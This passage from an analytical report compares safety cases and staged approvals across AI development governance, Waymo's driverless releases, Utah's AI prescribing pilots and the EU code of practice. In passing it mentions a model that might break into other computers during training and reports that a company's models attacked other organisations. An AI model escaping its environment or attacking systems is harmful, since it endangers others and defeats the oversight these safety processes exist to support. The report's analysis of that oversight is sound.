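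The register's third column is its weak point, because the signer may need the missing knowledge to judge whether a gap matters. The paper's example of harmless ignorance is not knowing how an evaluation works internally when only its result matters. But the outside review of DeepMind's case found that the design of the tests determined how much their results proved. An executive could therefore record a serious gap as harmless in good faith. It would be safer if the dissenter, or someone else who knows the tests, filled in that column separately and then compared answers with the signer.

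Barrett and colleagues showed that they could devise tests for all four subjects and all five abilities, but they did not take the tests themselves or try them on real decision-makers. The RobotCorp exercise is evidence that the documents can be written and that writing them raises useful questions. It is not yet evidence that people who pass make better decisions than people who fail. A researcher could find out by giving executives safety cases, some with planted flaws, and checking whether those who scored well on the tests reject the flawed cases more often. Researchers also need to measure how long the tests take, because there are twenty combinations of subject and ability, and a busy leader will be tempted to let a human or AI assistant draft all the answers.

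### Whether a safety case should decide

Some critics think sign-off would fail even if it were improved. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against requiring a company to halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument for a deployment unconvincing, which is a stricter arrangement than OpenAI's. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous development would continue, "but now with a stamp of approval".

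If no compelling case is possible, the gate should, if applied honestly, reject every dangerous model, because the developer carries the burden of proof. But Westover predicts that people will not apply it honestly when the arguments are confusing and a great deal of money depends on the result. The Nimrod sign-off makes that easy to believe. Westover also worries that the gate might hold models back for too long and let an adversary get ahead. A process without clear standards could lead to either dangerous approvals or excessive delays.

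The problem may be more than a temporary shortage of good tests. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), writing from within the safety engineering community at York, argues that the community's methods run into unsolved scientific questions as soon as anyone applies them to advanced AI. For example, engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system they are responsible for and its environment, but it is hard to say where that boundary should go for a model that might break into other computers during training.

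Westover also objects that a gate on deployment acts too late and ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a company's methods. It also gives a company a reason to avoid deploying models or testing them on risky tasks, which would leave the public less aware of what the models can do. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this objection because they apply during training, but they would still let a company go as fast as it liked if each run had an approved case.

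Westover would prefer blunter rules for now. One would forbid companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, and another would cap the computing power they spend on that research. The advantage of such rules is that an inspector can check them without judging a safety argument. But waiting does not in itself make a model safe, and the choice of six months depends on a view of the risk that deserves the same scrutiny as a safety case.

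Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for an auditor to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should start by producing evidence. They should form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the argument. Readers could also judge how well the evaluators had done their job, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

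Cotra still sees value in having outsiders evaluate safety cases, and accepts that commercial secrets will limit what they can publish. OpenAI's guidelines only partly meet the demand for openness. The company promises to publish the findings after a serious incident, but it sends the safety case itself to senior leaders, auditors and oversight bodies, so most outside scientists would see the evidence only after something had gone wrong.

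The best reply to both critics is that companies are making these decisions anyway. If OpenAI starts a training run without a safety case, it still relies on somebody's judgement that the run is safe enough. That judgement is limited by the same scientific ignorance, but nobody has to write the doubts down. According to The New York Times, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn them about weak security months before the company's models attacked other organisations. The executives ignored them and said that tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. Under the new guidelines, the same warning could go into a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Each leader with a veto would have the warning in front of them when deciding whether to approve the run.

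Executives in a hurry might still have approved it, but they could not have done so by leaving an email unanswered, and investigators would later have known who had accepted which risk. This is a good reason to require written cases and vetoes, but it doesn't make an approved case proof of safety. Westover's fear of false authority would be less serious if approvers wrote "we are proceeding despite these doubts" and listed them.

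Outsiders should also be able to tell whether the sign-off rules work. If OpenAI published how many runs its leaders had vetoed or delayed, and the main objection in each dissenting report, outsiders could compare the objections with what later went wrong. A long series of approvals over serious, unanswered objections would support Westover's argument.

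## Waymo: approving a driverless release and setting its limits

Managers at Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, regularly decide whether a new version of the driving software may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo sets targets before each review, whereas OpenAI's guidelines name the people who may stop a training run but give them no common limit on the risk they may accept. After each decision, Waymo's managers can compare their predictions with what happens on the road. By June 2026, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

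### Twelve criteria and three levels of review

The top-level claim of Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible sources of harm into three kinds. Harm can come from the car's design, such as a blind spot between sensors, from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist, or from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

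Waymo approves each release under its Safety Framework, a set of principles, test methods and governance rules, rather than with the safety case itself. The safety case is the argument that anyone who applies the framework consistently will approve only acceptably safe releases. This is practical for a company that keeps changing its software, but if the tests miss a fault, Waymo can approve a bad release even with a good safety case.

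Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve acceptance criteria that reviewers consider for every release.

| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have found the causes of hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could get in, and what damage they could do |
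| Verification and validation | Which requirements lack a passing test, and how much risk that leaves |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car avoids crashes that others start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
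| Rules of the road | How often it breaks traffic laws |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How it handles situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every bug, judged by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Which risks remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
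| Field safety | What problems the cars already on the road are having |

The owner of each method writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result.

The committee and the board use judgement to combine the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. No criterion outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked whole deployments. Relying on judgement avoids the false precision of multiplying doubtful confidence figures. But a good crash prediction could then outweigh a poor result on traffic laws,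 and outsiders cannot tell how much of one the board would trade for the other. A published minimum for each criterion would rule out the worst trade-offs.

### How Waymo records incomplete evidence

The safety case sets out the argument for each test method in a table. Besides the usual columns for the argument and its evidence, the table has a "Limitations/Scope" column, where the writers state what the evidence does not cover, and a "Counter Argument" column, where they describe alternatives to the method and explain why they rejected them. Favarò and colleagues added both columns because safety cases tend to collect only favourable evidence.

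Collision avoidance testing shows why the first column is useful. The tests simulate dangers created by other road users and compare the response of Waymo's software with that of a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road. They provide no evidence about dangers that the Waymo car creates, and weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. A reader who saw only a passing score could easily miss both gaps.

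Doubts about a particular release go into the reviews. If a risk stays above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it, it becomes an "Escalated Issue" with a deadline, and someone has to review and approve it. Under this rule, someone would have noticed if the Nimrod's hazard H73 had stayed unclassified, though a reviewer could still have rated it wrongly. New criteria only provide information at first and count formally once Waymo trusts them.

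The people who write the safety case don't run the tests, and a separate reviewer checks the case for bias. But they all work at Waymo, so these checks protect better against an engineer's attachment to a method than against the company's interest in expanding.

### Turning doubts into operating limits

The Safety Board decides whether and how to deploy a release. Its main tool is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the software may drive. Most other limits control how much and where it drives.

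| Limit | Doubt that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Cities | The same software may meet heavier rain or unfamiliar roads in one city than in another, so the board divides the permitted miles between them |
| Road types and speeds | Mistakes are more dangerous on fast roads, and the company has less experience there |
| Weather | Evidence about a new ability, such as driving in denser fog, may still be thin |
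| Fleet size | A rare fault may have escaped testing, so the board caps the total mileage |
| Speed of rollout | The release may behave differently from the predictions, so a few cars get it first |
| Safety driver | The software may not be ready to drive alone, so a trained specialist stays in the car |

Suppose the reviewers believe that a release causes at most one serious crash in 5 million miles. A cap of 1 million miles then keeps the expected number of serious crashes at 0.2 or below while they learn more. The cap limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt, which is a good reason to start small. But it doesn't make any single ride safer, so it is a poor response to evidence that the cars are dangerous.

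Limits can also interact. Waymo reports its recalls, which are usually software updates, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Separate limits on rain and speed could each look reasonable and still allow a car onto a faster road with a flooded lane.

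In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves Waymo's operational design domain, so Waymo does not set all the limits alone. Waymo attached the approved statement and map of November 2025 to a filing with another state regulator.

### Freeways, from employees to the public

Waymo began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix in early 2024, with employees as the only passengers. In November 2025, it opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Starting with employees limits which passengers are exposed to the risk, but other drivers on the freeway are also exposed and have not agreed to it. Such an expansion also requires separate reviews of whether the company can run the service and respond to incidents.

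NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of what followed. In six incidents in April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who felt "utterly helpless" as the car went through the cones.

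The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and fixed the root causes. The Safety Board asked for more information, then decided on a recall on 8 June. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, after a software update that improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down in them. According to Barmann, Bay Area freeway rides were about to return at the end of July.

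Because freeways were a separate part of the approval, Waymo could stop freeway service and keep its taxis running on other streets. The April remedy addressed the way cars had entered construction zones in Phoenix, but a month later cars entered them in a different way, which shows how easily a company can lift a limit too soon. Before lifting a limit, reviewers need evidence that the hazard itself has become rare, not just that its latest cause has been fixed.

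### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that a company cannot measure its death rate before approving a release. Take a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average in 2013. By the zero-failure rule explained earlier, the number of miles without a death needed to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher is

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million.

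When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and the company would have replaced the software several times by then.

The test is also hard to pass. A car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only about a 22% chance of completing that distance without a death. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two.

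Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the first figure, but Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven enough to compare them. The figure of 1.09 would also be a poor benchmark because it covers all American roads, including freeways and country roads, while Waymo mostly drives on city streets.

### What the crash record settles

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's safety data cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. The benchmark is the crash rate of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in those areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and includes crashes regardless of fault.

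Waymo publishes percentages and differences, which imply the counts below. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of rare events, and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
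| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

These reductions are too large for chance, or most plausible errors in the benchmark, to explain. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the benchmark for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% lower. Waymo's cars are also sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployments show a similar reduction.

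The intervals cover only chance variation, not uncertainty about the 32% or about time of day, which affects crash rates but can't be accounted for with the mileage data. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

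Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts more easily than its mileage, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. Companies need not report their miles, and Waymo does so voluntarily, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. The pattern it finds is consistent with Waymo's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but it cannot show how often either group crashes.

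The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these cities' ordinary streets. It does not settle how they compare on deaths, on freeways or in snow, or whether the latest release is as good as earlier ones were on average.

### School buses and safety performance indicators

A company that waits for crashes will learn of some false assumptions too late. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore uses safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt. Counts of dangerous behaviour are leading indicators, while crash counts are lagging indicators because they appear after the harm. Waymo adopted the general idea early. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*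 (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes monitoring after release as a check on the metrics that justified approval.

Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus at most once in 1,000 encounters. Monitors then count four wrong passes in 1,000 encounters. If the claim were true, four or more wrong passes would occur only about 2% of the time, so the company should stop relying on it. After a repair, the company would need about 3,000 encounters without a wrong pass, under the zero-failure rule, before relying on the claim again.

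Waymo had a real failure of this kind in 2025. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on.

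Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers noticed these events becoming more frequent and found the cause in October. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, the Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

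So far, the indicator had worked, because engineers found the fault before it injured a child. The fault would not have shown up in crash data. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), while Waymo maintained that its cars now did better than human drivers. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by then. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, which suggests that some happened before the August release and had another cause.

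On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it, and the first known failure, in September 2025, led to no citation. The number of wrong passes per 1,000 school bus encounters would be much more informative.

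Waymo could also have used an operating limit, such as the one Austin's schools requested when they asked it to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or would. The district was still repeating its request in January. Waymo would have lost service during some of its busiest hours, but the pause would have protected children until the company had shown that the repair worked. Waymo did pause freeway driving in a similar situation six months later.

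Waymo and the district also applied different acceptance criteria. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, many of whom also pass school buses illegally, while the district wanted the cars to obey the law. A safety case should state which criterion it claims to meet, because evidence that the cars meet the first may show that they fail the second.

### Chosen benchmarks, missing targets and pooled versions

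One criticism of Waymo's crash comparison is that its benchmark, the average driver, is too easy to beat because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, as well as people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers or human taxi drivers. In tests before release, it does compare its system with a stricter model of a sober, attentive driver. A comparison with newer cars over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. These replies are mostly convincing, though the most relevant comparison for a passenger choosing a ride would be a sober taxi driver in a new car.

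Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026), but its published safety case has larger gaps, which are harder to excuse. The 2023 paper calls itself "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the 2025 paper leaves out the targets. It argues that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum scores. Waymo (2025) adds that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness, and hopes that publishing its approach will help create one. Agreeing on measures first may be right for a common standard, but Waymo already uses internal targets to approve releases. Because it hasn't published them, readers can learn what the Safety Board considers but not what results it would reject.

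The third criticism is that the crash figures combine every version of the software, so a good record from older versions could hide a fault in a new one. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total, that safety researchers commonly pool versions and even manufacturers, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. The methods have also passed peer review, in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study led by Waymo staff. Peer review can confirm that the average is sound, but the average is weak evidence about the safety of any one release.

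The argument about certainty is correct for deaths. The releases of 20 August and 5 November 2025 were eleven weeks apart, enough time for Waymo's cars to drive about 22 million miles at two million a week. Even with no deaths in those miles, the 95% upper limit would be about 14 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twelve times the human rate. The argument is much weaker for injury crashes. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about 83 injury crashes and Waymo's cars would have about 15 at their average rate, a difference that is easy to detect. Waymo could therefore publish injury figures for each major release, along with leading indicators such as school bus violations.

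## Utah's AI prescribing pilot: loosening oversight in stages

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. Physicians check every prescription at first, and a smaller share once the system has a good record. Waymo takes a similarly gradual approach when it gives new software to a few cars before the rest of the fleet.

The app covers only mild to moderate acne and is available to adults in Utah for $4.99 a month. Users fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only from preapproved treatment options.

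### Three stages and the rules for advancing

Nolla describes the stages in a blog post, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' checks | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
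| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | – |

Some news reports describe the checks differently. ASCO AI in Oncology, for example, describes a single physician in stage 1 and a weekly sample in stage 3. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* matches Nolla's account on both points, so the monthly sample is probably right.

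To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. The state also requires that the system has not missed any "hard stops", which are rules that automatically block or escalate certain patients, such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

The 95% rule is a rough filter when it covers only 100 patients. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the launch. If the true rate is 96%, the system has about a one in five chance of scoring below 95 out of 100 by chance. A system with a true rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of passing.

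### What the state agreed to

Utah calls the arrangement "regulatory mitigation". The state sets aside particular rules for one company for a limited time, and the company must follow a safety protocol attached to the contract. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) specifies that the arrangement is not an endorsement of the product.

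The evidence requirements for starting a pilot are fairly loose. The state's form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks for "any evidence the product will work as intended" and gives published research, testing before deployment and clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as examples. Clinicians from outside the office review the proposal. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the applicant also supplies its insurance policy and a working version of the product for officials to test by attacking it. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. That figure comes from the company, and how much it proves depends on who judged the answers and how.

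The stopping rule is stricter. Nolla must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The system then immediately loses permission to prescribe alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything, even if nobody has proved that the AI caused the harm. The state can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason. A slow rise in minor mistakes would not trigger the automatic pause, so the state would have to notice it in Nolla's monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports. Those reports cover agreement rates, hard stops, escalations and complaints, and outside auditors check the underlying records.

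Nolla's terms of service cannot exclude responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. The company must carry insurance that covers AI errors or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind a prescribing AI bears the responsibility that a doctor who signs a prescription normally would.

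### Lessons from prescription renewals

Nolla's stages resemble those of an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) in October 2025. Under it, physicians approve renewals for the first 250 patients in advance, review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement names benchmarks, including how often the system's decisions match physicians', but gives no numbers for them. Officials and the company could have argued, after seeing the results, about what counted as good enough.

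Utah's later pilot agreements set more exact requirements. For the second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set gates of over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. Nolla's gate is lower, at 95%, even though new prescriptions are riskier than renewals. This may be reasonable, because two good dermatologists can choose different creams for the same patient, while a renewal is closer to a yes-or-no decision. But it also makes the agreement rate weak evidence of safety in Nolla's case, so the safeguards depend more on the rule about missed hard stops.

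The problem was worse in Doctronic's first stage, where 250 patients would have provided an average of 1.3 cases for each of about 190 drugs. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group advances. It also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead with the pilot without consulting it, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board worried that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A reviewer who checks renewals one at a time could easily miss this, since each renewal might look correct. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes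 that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state, and some of its members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

The Doctronic agreement also makes a physician's signature mean less. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the state has told the public that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to take action against a physician whose only reliance on the AI is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Such a physician has not accepted the risk of a particular prescription the way a duty holder accepts the risk of flying an aircraft.

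### What each stage can establish

By the zero-failure rule, 100 cases without a serious error put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, and 500 such cases put it at about 0.6%. If Nolla then treated 20,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would still mean 120 serious errors.

The table shows how often each check would give a reassuring or a worrying result for systems with different true error rates. The last column assumes a sample of 50 prescriptions, which would be 10% of a month's total if Nolla issued 500 a month.

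| True rate of serious errors | No error in 100 cases | No error in 500 cases | At least one error in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Below 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 5% |

Stage 1 is good at detecting a system that makes serious errors often, but a system that makes them in 1% of cases has a better than one in three chance of passing. Stage 2 would almost certainly detect the problem in that system. Neither stage can distinguish a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 from zero.

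Stage 3 is weaker than it looks because a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any particular error, however many prescriptions the system issues. If the error rate were 1%, the 450 cases reviewed over nine months would have a 99% chance of including at least one error, but sampling is much less useful for catching a sudden change. If an update raised the error rate to 1%, reviewers would take about two and a half months on average to see the first mistake, while the system issued five wrong prescriptions a month. The reviews of side effects and escalations should shorten this delay, but only for errors that somebody notices.

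All these figures are based on the assumptions that early patients resemble later ones and that reviewers catch every error. The first people to try a prescribing app may be younger or healthier than those who follow. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the limits rise to about 3.7% and 0.75%. Some errors can't be detected from the photographs and answers given to the AI, so a second physician with the same information wouldn't catch them either.

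### Why the short drug list does more

Suppose a drug causes a life-threatening reaction in 1 patient in 50,000. In a pilot with 500 patients, there is a 99% chance that none will have the reaction. It would take about 150,000 patients without a reaction to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 50,000. Taking the drug off the list removes the risk from the first day.

Nolla's system may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The state forbids it to prescribe any oral medication, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. If the system picks the wrong treatment, the likely result is irritated skin or acne that doesn't improve. As Aaron and Robertson (2026) point out in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, Doctronic's list includes antidepressants, hormones and anticlotting drugs. A mistake with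 an anticlotting drug can lead to a stroke or serious bleeding, so the same number of error-free cases is much less reassuring for Doctronic than for Nolla.

The list works only if ordinary software enforces it, so that a mistake by the AI cannot bypass it. Utah wants future proposals for new prescriptions to include fixed, rules-based limits of this kind. The list also doesn't prevent a wrong diagnosis. If the system mistakes another skin disease for acne, the delay in treating that disease may harm the patient even if the cream does not. The rule excluding pregnant patients depends on patients knowing and reporting that they are pregnant.

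### Change control plans and hazard logs

If Nolla replaced its image model after 400 patients, reaching 500 clean cases would provide little evidence about the new model. US and English regulators have each developed a way to record this kind of uncertainty for medical software.

The FDA uses predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer normally needs new permission before it makes a significant change to a medical device. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided they pass. Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

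England's health service uses clinical safety cases. One mandatory standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers of health software, and another, DCB0160, applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Each manufacturer or organisation must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log with the causes, possible harm, controls and remaining risk for every known hazard. It then argues in a clinical safety case report that the remaining risk is acceptable. The health service was reviewing both standards in 2025.

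An invented change control plan entry for Nolla might read: "We may retrain the image model on new photographs. The new version must recognise 98% of severe cases in a fixed test set, with separate results for each skin tone. Otherwise the old version stays." An invented hazard log entry might read: "The system mistakes another disease for acne. Possible harm: late diagnosis. Control: weekly check-ins, with referral to a clinician if the skin does not improve. Remaining risk: medium."

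The plan is better than a hazard log at preventing arguments after the fact, because the pass mark is set before the result is known. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer intends to make. A hazard log can also record a patient misreading a question, a clinic no longer following up, or a doubt that nobody knows how to measure. However, hazards can sit in a log without anyone resolving them, as happened with the Nimrod. A staged pilot could use both, and the plan should state how many cases physicians must review again after each kind of update.

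It is unsettled whether Nolla needs the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device. Utah says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

### Access, learning and the people who go first

The main argument for starting before the evidence is complete is that many people now get no treatment or wait a long time for it. Doctronic's proposal reports that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases would have more time for melanoma. The possible benefit is larger for renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s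 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. But people miss their medication for many reasons, and faster renewals would help with only some of them.

Real use can also reveal things that tests on old cases can't, such as whether patients take usable photographs at home and come back when a treatment fails. So far, Utah has learned more about safety than about benefits. After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The worst disagreements between the system and clinicians carried a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when they deliberately attacked the system. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it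 had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. A comparison group, such as patients waiting to see a dermatologist, would show whether the access argument is true.

One objection to the pilot is that patients bear the risk while the company and the state learn. Nolla's patients do give informed consent, unlike the other drivers on a freeway with Waymo's cars. The first hundred patients are also the best protected, because two physicians approve everything they receive. The risk to each patient probably rises in stage 2, when someone could use the wrong cream for a week before a physician looks at the case. Patients should therefore know which stage they are in when they consent.

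Reviewers also come to rely on the system they are checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Utah's rule for advancing depends on how often physicians agree with the AI, so any mistakes they accept count as agreement. If Nolla's system were wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the physicians accepted half of those mistakes, they would record 95% agreement and the system would pass. Having two physicians work independently does not solve this if both see the AI's choice first. They could instead choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. The state could also add some deliberately wrong prescriptions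 to the stage 1 reviews, block them from reaching patients, and count how many the physicians catch.

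## The EU code of practice: writing down the reasons for release

Utah and Nolla agreed on written conditions before the pilot began, while the European Union leaves more to the developer. A company releasing one of the most capable general-purpose AI models there can set its own criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether the model meets them, and send the regulator its written reasons. The regulator does not approve the release in advance, but it can demand more evidence and, in extreme cases, have the model withdrawn.

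The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, with numbered measures under each. The main document the chapter calls for is the Model Report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The code of practice's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

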